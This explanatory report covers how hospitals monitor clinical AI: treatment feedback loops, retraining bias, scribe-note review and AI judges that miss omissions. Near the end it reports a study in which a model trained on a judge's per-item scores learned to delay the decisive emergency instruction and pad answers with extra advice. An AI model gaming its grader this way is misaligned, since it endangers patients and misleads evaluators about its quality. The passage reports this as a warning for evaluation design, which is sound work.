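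This could partly explain some poor results from AI in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility for the Epic Sepsis Model, which found only a third of sepsis cases in the evaluation described earlier. But treatment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even if doctors had prevented half of the cases the model flagged, its true sensitivity by the formula would be only about 50%.

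### Predictions that confirm themselves

A pessimistic prediction can have the opposite effect if it leads doctors to give less care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

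Suppose the centre has 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours:

| | Alive at six months when everyone was treated | Alive at six months under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

In this hypothetical example, twenty more patients die within six months after the launch, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would consider the launch a success. Doctors do use predictions this way. In small-cell lung cancer, prognostic scores such as the Manchester score are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

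Whether a change in AUROC is good news therefore depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case with two groups of patients, in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Before the AI | With the AI, the hospital treats | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one treated | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
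| Everyone treated | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The deterioration example belongs in the top row and the radiotherapy example in the bottom row. Most hospitals already treated some patients before they adopted the AI, so they can't get the answer from the table alone. AUROC can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a change in the data.

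Calibration has the same problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was well calibrated before launch can stay well calibrated afterwards only if it made no difference to patients, either because doctors treated everyone as before or because they changed treatment only where it had no effect. In the ward example, the flagged patients had an average predicted risk of 40%, and 20% of them deteriorated. If 40% had still deteriorated, the predictions would have looked perfect even though the alerts had achieved nothing.

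### Why comparing accepted with rejected alerts does not help

A hospital can't reliably measure the AI's benefit by comparing patients whose alerts doctors accepted with patients whose alerts they rejected, because doctors accept and reject alerts for reasons related to how ill the patient is.

Suppose doctors on the ward accept 120 of the 200 alerts, mostly for patients who look unwell, and reject 80. Without treatment, 60 of the 120 would deteriorate (50%), compared with 20 of the 80 (25%). Treatment again prevents half of the 60 from deteriorating, so 30 of the 120 deteriorate. Both groups now have a rate of 25%, so comparing them suggests that acting on alerts does nothing, although it prevented 30 patients from deteriorating.

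The bias can also make the AI look better than it is. If doctors reject alerts for dying patients who have chosen comfort care, the rejected group will do badly, and accepting alerts will seem to save lives even if the treatment is useless.

The best-known real comparison is a study of TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) after adjustment for other differences between patients. The study did not randomise clinicians' responses, so the patients who received quick responses may have been easier to recognise or to save.

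Accepting a recommendation also doesn't guarantee that the patient receives the recommended treatment. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that clinicians may modify a recommendation, and that staff may not carry out the treatment a clinician decided on. If a doctor accepts an alert and orders antibiotics that arrive six hours late, the log still records an acceptance.

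### Withholding some outputs at random

The most direct remedy is to keep the AI in silent mode for a random group of patients and measure its accuracy on them. Penda Health did something similar with its hidden alerts, but divided clinicians rather than patients. The method mainly assumes that the output stays hidden and that doctors don't treat these patients differently because of what they have learned from the AI's other alerts.

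If the AI works, hiding its outputs harms some patients. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, the hospital needs about 250 deteriorations among patients whose outputs are hidden. At the ward's rate of 10%, that takes 2,500 patients. The AI would have flagged 200 of the 250, and treatment would have prevented 100 of those deteriorations. Some of those 100 patients might still get treatment because a nurse notices that they are ill, but the rest would deteriorate because the outputs were hidden.

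Ansari and colleagues object that the hospital would in effect be running a permanent or recurring trial, and that once clinicians rely on the AI, hiding its output may put patients at risk or unfairly deprive them of resources. The objection is weaker at launch, when nobody knows whether the AI helps, so launch is the best time to randomise.

A hospital can also randomise whole wards or teams. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this kind of trial the best way to show that using a model is safe. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites one such trial, in which CONCERN, an early-warning system based on nurses' records, reduced mortality by 35.6% and length of stay by 11.2%. Such a trial measures whether the AI helps patients, and it can also measure the AI's accuracy if the AI runs silently on the control wards. But Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues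 (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

Another design, called regression discontinuity, measures an alert's effect without hiding any alerts. If the AI sends an alert at a predicted risk of 20%, patients at 19% and 21% should be almost equally ill, but only those at 21% trigger an alert. Comparing their outcomes shows the alert's effect on patients near the threshold, but not on those far above it, such as at 60%. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) explains that the usual method fails if the model keeps updating itself, because earlier patients' outcomes then influence later patients' predictions and treatment. The paper proposes a version for such models.

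### Using patient outcomes as a substitute

A hospital could track patient outcomes instead of trying to measure the AI's accuracy. On the example ward, the share of patients who deteriorate falls from 10% to 6% after launch. Tracking outcomes takes little extra work, because hospitals already collect such figures, and it puts no patient at extra risk.

However, it assumes that nothing else affects the outcome. Ansari and colleagues note that outcomes may improve because of the season or a change in practice, and may fail to improve because clinicians ignore an accurate AI or have no effective treatment. Suppose a fault halves the AI's sensitivity to 40%. Treatment then saves 20 patients instead of 40, and the deterioration rate rises from 6% to 8%. A bad winter that raised the underlying risk from 10% to about 13% would produce the same rise.

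The ethical problem is that the hospital might withdraw an AI that saves lives or keep one that has stopped working, and either mistake would harm patients. Recording how often clinicians follow the AI's advice would reduce this risk. Balcarcel and colleagues argue that if clinicians follow the advice closely and the AI seems to become less accurate, the cause may be that treatment is preventing the outcomes it predicted. A fall in accuracy is more worrying when clinicians ignore most alerts.

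### Modelling the treatment

Statistical models can estimate what would have happened without the AI. Another proposal is to include treatment among the AI's inputs. Ansari and colleagues doubt that this will work with most existing models, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. A model trained on records of that care may associate antibiotics with danger and raise a patient's predicted risk after she receives them.

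They propose estimating the treatment's effect separately. Let *c* be the share of all patients whom the AI saved from deteriorating, *f* the share it flagged, *d* the share who deteriorated and *u* the share who deteriorated without a flag. Then:

true positive predictive value = apparent positive predictive value + *c* / *f*

true sensitivity = 1 − *u* / (*d* + *c*)

On the example ward, *c* is 4%, *f* is 20%, *d* is 6% and *u* is 2%. The formulas give 20% + 4%/20% = 40% and 1 − 2%/10% = 80%, which are the true values.

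The difficulty is finding *c*, because nobody can observe which patients would have deteriorated. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from the number of patients treated and the average benefit to each:

*c* = (share treated now × average benefit now) − (share treated before the AI × average benefit then)

If the ward did not give this treatment before the AI, and now gives it to 20% of patients, lowering their risk by an average of 20 percentage points, *c* is 4%.

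The estimate of the benefit must account for every factor that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and no test can confirm that it does. If doctors treat patients who look ill in ways that the record doesn't capture, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. If the estimated benefit were 10 percentage points instead of 20, for example, the corrected positive predictive value would be 30%, not 40%. The error matters less when the AI changes who gets treatment but not how many do, as with beds in a full intensive care unit, because errors in the estimated benefit before and after launch then largely cancel.

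In Ansari and colleagues' simulations of a million patients, the corrected figures were close to the true ones. When the AI raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected positive predictive value had a relative error of about 65%. But the simulated clinicians ignored information that only they could see, so the simulations did not test the assumption most likely to fail on a real ward.

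The method also requires a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it can't be used for an AI like BEACON in Bern, which updates its prediction every five minutes. And it assumes that only alerts change care. Under that assumption, the negative predictive value needs no correction and stays at 97.5% on the example ward. The assumption fails if doctors watch unflagged patients less closely because the AI raised no alert.

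The main ethical objection to the correction is that it could also hide an AI's poor performance. Suppose the treatment does nothing and the AI's true positive predictive value is 20%. A hospital that wrongly assumes the 20-point benefit would correct the figure to 40%, crediting the AI with saving patients who were never going to deteriorate.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a more ambitious alternative in which the AI predicts each patient's outcome under each possible treatment, so its predictions remain meaningful when practice changes. Ideally, developers would build such a model with data from randomised trials. If they use ordinary records, it depends on the same untestable assumption.

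### Monitoring only patients whose treatment did not change

A hospital can also monitor the AI only on patients who received standard care alone, since no extra treatment altered their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show when this is valid. These patients are mostly at low risk, so the AI's overall AUROC or error rate among them is misleading. The hospital should instead compare outcomes over time among patients with the same predicted risk, and at least one of two conditions must hold.

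The simpler condition is that, among patients with the same score and recorded facts, doctors' treatment decisions don't depend on who would deteriorate without treatment. This resembles the condition for correcting verification bias. Otherwise, the gap between the deterioration rate of untreated patients and the risk for all patients with that score must stay constant. Suppose patients with a score of 40% really have a 40% risk without treatment, but those left untreated deteriorate only 25% of the time because doctors tend to leave healthier patients untreated. If the untreated rate rises to 35% and the gap is still 15 points, the true risk has risen to 50%. The hospital can detect this rise without knowing the size of the gap.

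The gap may change as clinicians trust the AI more, or if they notice a fault and start relying on their own judgment. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, clinicians' habits and the AI's performance changed at the same time, and the chance of detecting the fault fell by 30%.

Doctors' trust in the AI causes another problem even when the conditions hold. If doctors treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, the hospital has almost no data on untreated high-risk patients. Feng and colleagues found that this greatly delayed detection of faults that mainly affected high-risk patients, but made little difference when a fault affected low-risk patients equally.

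Feng and colleagues also tried the method on stored records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea after surgery. They left out patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs, whom they counted as treated. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020, with signs that the change had begun in May. The hospital had changed how it gave the drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, so the cause was not clear from the alarm.

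This kind of monitoring is inexpensive and does not require withholding anything from patients. Its ethical weakness is that it gives the least protection to patients whose care the AI changes most, including those who receive unnecessary antibiotics because of a false alert. Feng and colleagues suggest that a hospital may need to randomise some patients to fill this gap, but the objection to withholding would then apply again.

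Randomising treatment does not always speed up detection. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, simulated an AI that predicts hospital readmission and influences which patients get a follow-up appointment. Randomising the appointments revealed a fault sooner if it concerned patients with an appointment, but later if it concerned patients without one, because doctors gave fewer appointments when they chose who got them, which produced more data on patients without one. A chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change in everyone's risk, partly because the AI's launch had already lowered its apparent positive predictive value, but it was sometimes among the slowest in other cases.

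### Retraining on records that the AI has altered

Retraining an AI on recent records, a natural response when it seems to have become less accurate, can lead a ward to stop treatment that was working. On the example ward, those records show that only 20% of the flagged patients deteriorated, so a new version trained on them would give similar patients a risk of 20% instead of 40%. If the ward treats patients only at a risk of 30% or more, it would stop treating them, and the number who deteriorate would rise from 40 back to 80. The next version, trained on the records of these untreated patients, would put the risk at 40% again.

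Pessimistic predictions can instead become permanent. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't receive ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. Even if ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records wouldn't reflect it, because none of them would have received it.

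Wrong diagnoses can enter the training data in a similar way. *MLHOps* (2023) warns that retraining can amplify errors and lead to more false positives. In the brain-bleed example, radiologists accept 142 false flags and report them as bleeds. An AI retrained on those reports would learn to flag more scans like those 142.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) estimated the damage by simulating the use of AI in 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, with varying levels of treatment effectiveness and clinician adherence:

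| What the hospital does | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Retrains a model that predicts death, once | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Builds that model after another, for kidney injury, is already in use | It loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The specificity figures are for a fixed sensitivity of 90%, so the loss in specificity means more false alarms. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the retrained and newly built models did worse than the original in every scenario. A hospital can therefore worsen a model's performance without retraining it, by introducing another model that changes the same patients' care.

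In the simulation, no method of updating worked in all settings. Retraining only on patients who received standard care can work, but it relies on the same conditions as monitoring them. In their nausea example, Feng and colleagues retrained the model on 40% of the untreated patients and monitored it on the other 60%, because using the same outcomes for both would bias the monitoring. The retrained model stayed calibrated, and its AUROC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63.

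For any of these corrections, the hospital needs to know which patients' care the AI could have influenced. The simulation study concludes that hospitals may have to record each use of a model to keep predictive models viable. The log described earlier can supply part of this information if it shows whether a clinician saw the alert, but someone also has to link the log to what treatment the patient received and when.

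## Reviewing AI that writes notes, messages and advice

A clinic note, a reply to a patient or a paragraph of advice has no single right version, unlike a flag for a brain bleed, which is either right or wrong. Two doctors could write different but equally good notes about the same consultation. Clinicians therefore usually edit AI-written text rather than accept or reject it outright, sometimes to correct an error and sometimes to suit their own taste.

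Omissions are especially hard to review. Suppose an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note, leaves out that the doctor told the patient to go to an emergency department if the chest pain returned. The doctor could see and delete a false statement, but to notice this omission she has to remember what she said. The review *For the record* also describes this difficulty.

### What edits measure

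Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The supplier calculated:

share changed = (words added + words deleted + words substituted) / words in the final note

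In the 960 notes with usable data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

Edit distance measures how much text a clinician changed, but not how much the changes mattered. Correcting one wrong dose in a 200-word note changes 0.5% of it, while turning the same note into bullet points might change 40%.

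Someone has to read the edits to tell changes in clinical content from changes in wording. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes. One clinician had changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg", while another had merely shortened "right arm" to "R arm". Of the edited passages, 40% involved tests and procedures, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and only 7% language style. The people classifying the edits agreed only moderately with one another.

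Even an edit to a clinical fact doesn't prove that the AI made a mistake. Clinicians sometimes add information that the AI never had, such as a test result that arrived later or a conversation it didn't record. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added 18,140 words to 248 drafts and deleted only 2,274, but the scribe may not have had the information for all of those additions. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, estimate that more than 45% of edited notes in a set of 30,000 contained at least one change that the AI's input did not support. Clinicians also edit to meet billing and legal requirements, according to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*.

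This matters if a developer uses the edits for training. A scribe trained to reproduce test results that it never received will learn to invent them. Jeong and colleagues, who include staff of the scribe company Abridge, tested this with simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. Training on all the edits made the models write more unsupported content. When the researchers removed unsupported edits and personal preferences before training, the models kept much of the improvement and mostly wrote only what their input supported.

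A hospital can measure how often a scribe makes errors by asking clinicians to check its drafts and classify the errors they find. In the Davis pilot, physicians checked 356 drafts of their own notes for four types of error and rated the severity of each. They found omissions in 18% of drafts, invented content in 11.5%, material from the conversation that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%, and bias in 1.1%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds. The physicians were volunteers working from memory, so they could have missed omissions of details they had also forgotten.

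### Drafts that nobody edits

A clinician may sign a draft unedited because it is good or because they didn't read it. If serious errors were as common in the 143 unedited notes at Davis as in the drafts that physicians checked, about eight patients' records now contain a serious error. The true number is probably lower, because physicians have more reason to edit a bad draft, but the edit data can't show how much lower.

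Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes to spot changes in physicians' vigilance. That share could also rise because the scribe has improved, so the hospital would need to check the quality of the drafts too.

Timestamps can sometimes show that a clinician signed a draft without reading all of it. The median draft in the emergency department study had 168 words, which takes about 42 seconds to read at the speed the researchers assumed. A clinician who signed it after five seconds can't have read it all, but one who signed after two minutes may have read it carefully or been interrupted.

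Figures for individual clinicians also help. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 28 of the 207 clinicians rewrote drafts heavily and four changed almost nothing. A department's average would not identify those four clinicians, and their notes are an obvious place to start an audit.

The share of AI-drafted patient messages that clinicians use depends on how use is defined. In the Dutch study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the AI's draft for 529 of 919 replies (58%), but only 227 of those replies (25% of the total) kept more than 10% of the draft's text.

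Many edits to messages have little to do with safety. Doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) made 84 corrections to AI-written answers. They removed redundant detail in 63 of them and fixed wrong or ambiguous content in 27. A doctor can shorten a draft, add a greeting and still send it with a dangerous error, so an edited message hasn't necessarily been checked for errors.

### Planted errors in patient messages

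A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors correct such errors before "sending" a reply. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 sites each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four. Yet 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% said they were safe to use.

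As in the image-reading experiments described earlier, no real patients were at risk, and errors may have been more common than in practice. The study was also small, so two thirds is a rough estimate. The study is still strong evidence that a doctor's approval of a message does not prove the message is correct.

### Penda Health's log of responses to warnings

At Penda Health in Kenya, the clinician writes the record and an AI tool called AI Consult comments on it. The tool marks each part of the record green, yellow or red, and the clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing. If she changes the record, the tool checks it again, so the log contains what she wrote before and after each warning.

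*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* covers almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda showed the AI's warnings to 57 clinicians and hid them from 49 others. The main measure was the share of visits "left in red", where the AI's final response to at least one part of the record was still red. This share began at 35–40% in both groups, so the warnings initially made little difference. Penda then made the software more reliable, coached clinicians and told each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among the others.

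Clinicians who saw the warnings also began to trigger them less often. The share of their visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. This suggests they had learned from earlier warnings.

A visit left in red can mean that the clinician never saw the warning, didn't read it or disagreed with it. Clearing a warning doesn't prove that care improved either, since the AI checks only the record and a clinician might clear the warning by typing more. For the study, 108 physicians therefore rated 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had seen warnings. Clinicians who had seen warnings made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who had not. OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

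In these ratings, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended in green. A red result was therefore a useful warning, but treatment could still be wrong when the result was green.

Clinicians could also click thumbs up or down. They rated 12.5% of the 155,450 responses and approved 94.5% of those they rated. Because the rest went unrated, the approval rate across all responses could be anywhere from 12% to 99%, by the same calculation as for PACS-AI.

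A later randomised trial at Penda compared 52 clinicians who had AI Consult with 51 who did not. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Any benefit to patients over that period was probably modest.

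The trial also had experts review 1,000 red warnings:

| Experts' finding | Warnings |
|---|---|
| AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| AI's advice neutral | 40 |
| AI's advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |

If Penda had counted every warning that clinicians didn't fully follow as an AI error, it would have counted 805 errors instead of 42. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

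### AI judges and missing facts

Expert review on this scale is expensive, so researchers and suppliers also use AI judges, models that grade another AI's output against written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a supplier whose scribe drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. At 38 seconds per note, physicians would need more than 10,000 hours just to fill in the Davis form for a million notes.

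AI judges detect false statements much better than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at an AI evaluation company, tested AI judges on 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had an intact note and one with a single fact removed, added or altered. The study measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones.

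Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge model nothing specific to check. Rewording the question or combining several votes didn't help much. The judge did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of notes that had an omission and 6.2% of intact notes.

The detection rate is still low. Suppose a scribe omits something important from 180 of 1,000 notes, the rate physicians reported at Davis. If the judge performed as it did in the test, it would flag 66 of these notes, along with 51 that had no important omission. It would pass the other 883, of which 114 (13%) would have an important omission. The judge might perform differently on a hospital's own notes, because the best cut-off scores in the test did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

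Human reviewers may not share AI judges' weakness at catching omissions. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors. A second AI judge could therefore be less useful than a clinician, especially if both AI judges miss the same omissions.

### How one instruction changed the error rate

The number of errors found also depends on the judge's instructions. In *One note in three* (2026), the same team, Fox, Markham and colleagues, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. One model searched for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. The panel confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Some notes of telephone calls, for example, described a physical examination that could not have happened.

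The team then had a judge recheck 1,295 of the possible errors. The judge confirmed 9.3%, or about 120, under a strict instruction to reject any it could reasonably refute. It confirmed 79.0%, or about 1,020, under a more lenient instruction. The model, the notes and all other settings were the same.

Neither figure can be taken as the true one. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors that the panel had confirmed, but also judged all nine sampled errors that the panel had rejected to be real. The strict instruction therefore excluded some real errors, but the sample doesn't show how often the panel was wrong overall, because the rejected errors were drawn only from those the panel had rated important.

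A hospital that changed its judge's instruction could therefore see the measured error rate jump eightfold, even if the scribe had not changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend fixing the judge's model version, instructions, criteria and settings before testing it, and treating any change to them as a new judge.

### How 90% agreement can hide zero sensitivity

Suppliers may report how often a judge agrees with clinicians. This figure can be high even if the judge finds none of the dangerous notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate this with 100 notes that clinicians and a judge check for one item, whether the note preserved an emergency instruction. A note without it is unsafe. The judge disagrees with the clinicians on ten notes in both of these cases:

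| | Unsafe notes common | Unsafe notes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, and the judge flags it | 45 | 0 |
| Unsafe, but the judge passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Safe, but the judge flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Safe, and the judge passes it | 45 | 90 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% (45 of 50) | 0% (0 of 5) |

When unsafe notes are rare, nearly all the agreement comes from safe notes, just as the AI's overall accuracy in the brain-bleed example came mostly from scans without a bleed.

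Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the rare case, the clinicians and the judge each call 5% of notes unsafe. They would agree by chance on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5% of notes, and they actually agree on 90%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.80 in the common case. The low kappa is a sign of a problem, but only the full table shows that the judge missed all five unsafe notes.

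Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of an AI that advises on children's care. The judges in that evaluation agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale, but when asked for a pass or fail, the same judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

The clinicians' labels can also be uncertain. In another study they cite, three urologists reviewed an AI's flags on 124 consultations and agreed only slightly to fairly on which were meaningful. An expert panel can settle whether a note contains an emergency instruction, but clinicians may reasonably disagree about whether it is complete enough. On questions like the second, Abou Mrad and colleagues want the report to show where the judge falls within the range of clinicians' opinions.

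### When the judge also chooses or trains the AI

A judge's blind spots do more damage once a team uses its scores to improve the AI. Suppose the team compares two prompts for a scribe. The judge finds 90% of false statements and no missing facts, it raises no false alarms, and no note has both kinds of error:

| Share of notes | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| With a false statement | 8% | 4% |
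| With a missing fact | 5% | 15% |
| With an error that the judge finds | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| With any error | 13% | 19% |

The new prompt could produce this result just by making the notes shorter, since shorter notes contain fewer statements that could be false. The team would choose it because the error rate measured by the judge halved, even though the true error rate rose by almost half. Trying more prompts would make the team more likely to find one that scores well because of the judge's weakness.

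Training on the judge's scores can have the same effect. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which a model earned points for each item of good advice. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. The study did not measure harm to patients.

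The judge therefore can't be the only test of an AI it helped choose or train. A second judge from another company is a weak substitute for clinician review, because it may share the first judge's errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues want clinicians to compare the new version with the old one on cases that nobody used during development, without knowing which version wrote each output or how the judge scored it. A team that uses the results to revise the AI needs new cases for the next test.

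In a review that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, 13 of 49 healthcare studies using AI judges did not validate the judge with human experts. The others used a median of three experts.

### Monitoring both the AI and its judge

After launch, a fall in the scores the judge gives could come from a change in the scribe, the patients or the judge. A fixed reference set of notes that clinicians have already labelled helps to identify the cause. Suppose the judge normally fails 30 of 200 reference notes. If it fails 60 after an update, the judge has changed, because the notes are the same. If it still fails the same 30 but fails twice as many new notes as before, the scribe or the patients are more likely to have changed.

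The set needs enough unsafe notes to measure sensitivity, and five would be too few. It also becomes less representative as patients and note templates change, so a judge could score as well as before on the old notes but miss new kinds of error.

If an update makes the scribe drop emergency instructions and the judge's criteria don't mention them, the judge's scores will stay the same, both on the reference set and on new notes. Clinicians therefore also need to review a random sample of the new notes that the judge passed. Sending them only the notes the judge marks as doubtful won't solve this, because the judge can't mark an error it doesn't recognise. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly by Google staff, also combines AI judges with expert review, and warns that user complaints are unlikely to be enough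 for monitoring.

The reviewers need the transcript or recording because they can't tell from the note alone what it left out. They should not see the judge's verdict, which could sway them as a wrong AI suggestion sways people reading images. If the judge can block notes or send them back for revision, clinicians should also sample the notes it rejected. Otherwise, the hospital won't learn how often the judge discards a correct note or replaces it with a worse one.

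## What happens after a warning, and who is responsible

A rise in flags, a run of rejections or a drop in an AI judge's scores is only a sign that something may have changed. Staff then have to find the cause and decide whether to keep using the AI while they investigate.

### From a warning to a cause

Suppose the AI for brain bleeds runs on about 200 scans a week, and the dashboard shows that the share of scans flagged has risen from 9% to 13%. Staff should first check the number itself. If half of the scans normally come from outpatients without bleeds, and the routing software stops sending those, the AI will flag about 13 of the remaining 100. The share rises to 13% even though the number of flags has fallen from 18 to 13, and the fault is in the routing.

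If the AI did run on all 200 scans, it raised 26 flags instead of the usual 18. Chance alone would produce at least 26 flags in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. A second week like the first would be much stronger evidence of a real change, because chance would produce at least 52 flags in 400 scans only about once in 200 times. While staff wait for the second week's results, they can check within minutes whether anyone has changed the AI's version, its threshold or a scanner's software.

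After a warning, two tests that Stanford Health Care uses can separate a fault in the AI from a fault in its data. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven tools that use a language model to read patients' records for a fixed task. For each new tool, Stanford keeps a set of test patients with answers that clinicians have checked. It reruns the tool on these patients whenever the underlying model changes, and it periodically fetches some of their records again to compare them with the stored copies.

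The same tests would work for brain scans. If the AI gives different answers when rerun on stored scans, the AI or its settings have changed. If its answers are the same but freshly fetched copies of those scans differ from the stored ones, the fault is in the data feed. If neither test shows a difference, the new scans have probably changed because of the patients, the scanner or which scans doctors order.

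An expert can narrow down the cause by rereading the 52 flagged scans, which takes less than three hours. In two ordinary weeks, about 17 of the AI's 36 flags are correct. If twice as many patients have bleeds, about 34 of the 52 flags will be correct, but if a scanner upgrade has caused false flags, only about 17 will be.

The cause may also lie with the users. Under the human oversight framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), reviewers should consider both drift and misuse caused by the interface, heavy workload or poor training. A falling disagreement rate, for instance, may mean that radiologists are accepting more false flags.

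### Choosing a response

According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a hospital whose AI has become less accurate should review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw it, depending on the risk. For the brain-bleed AI, the choice might look like this:

| What staff find | Response |
|---|---|
| More patients have bleeds, and the AI is as accurate as before | Continue, and plan for more urgent readings |
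| The scores have shifted, but bleeds still score higher than clear scans | Recalibrate, using scans with known diagnoses |
| Only one scanner is affected | Restrict the AI to the other scanners |
| The AI may be missing more bleeds, and nobody knows why | Pause, but keep it running in silent mode |
| The AI no longer helps, even after repairs | Withdraw it |

Recalibrating the AI requires known diagnoses, because a threshold that only restores the old flag rate could make the AI miss more bleeds. Silent mode lets staff keep collecting evidence during a pause.

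Switching off an imperfect AI can also harm patients, so the hospital needs to know how inaccurate it must become before patients are better off without it. In the running example, radiologists working alone miss 10% of bleeds, or 50 of 500. When they use the AI, they reject 5% of its true flags and overlook about 27% of the bleeds it misses, so they miss about 41. If *s* is the AI's sensitivity:

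share of bleeds missed with the AI = *s* × 0.05 + (1 − *s*) × 0.27

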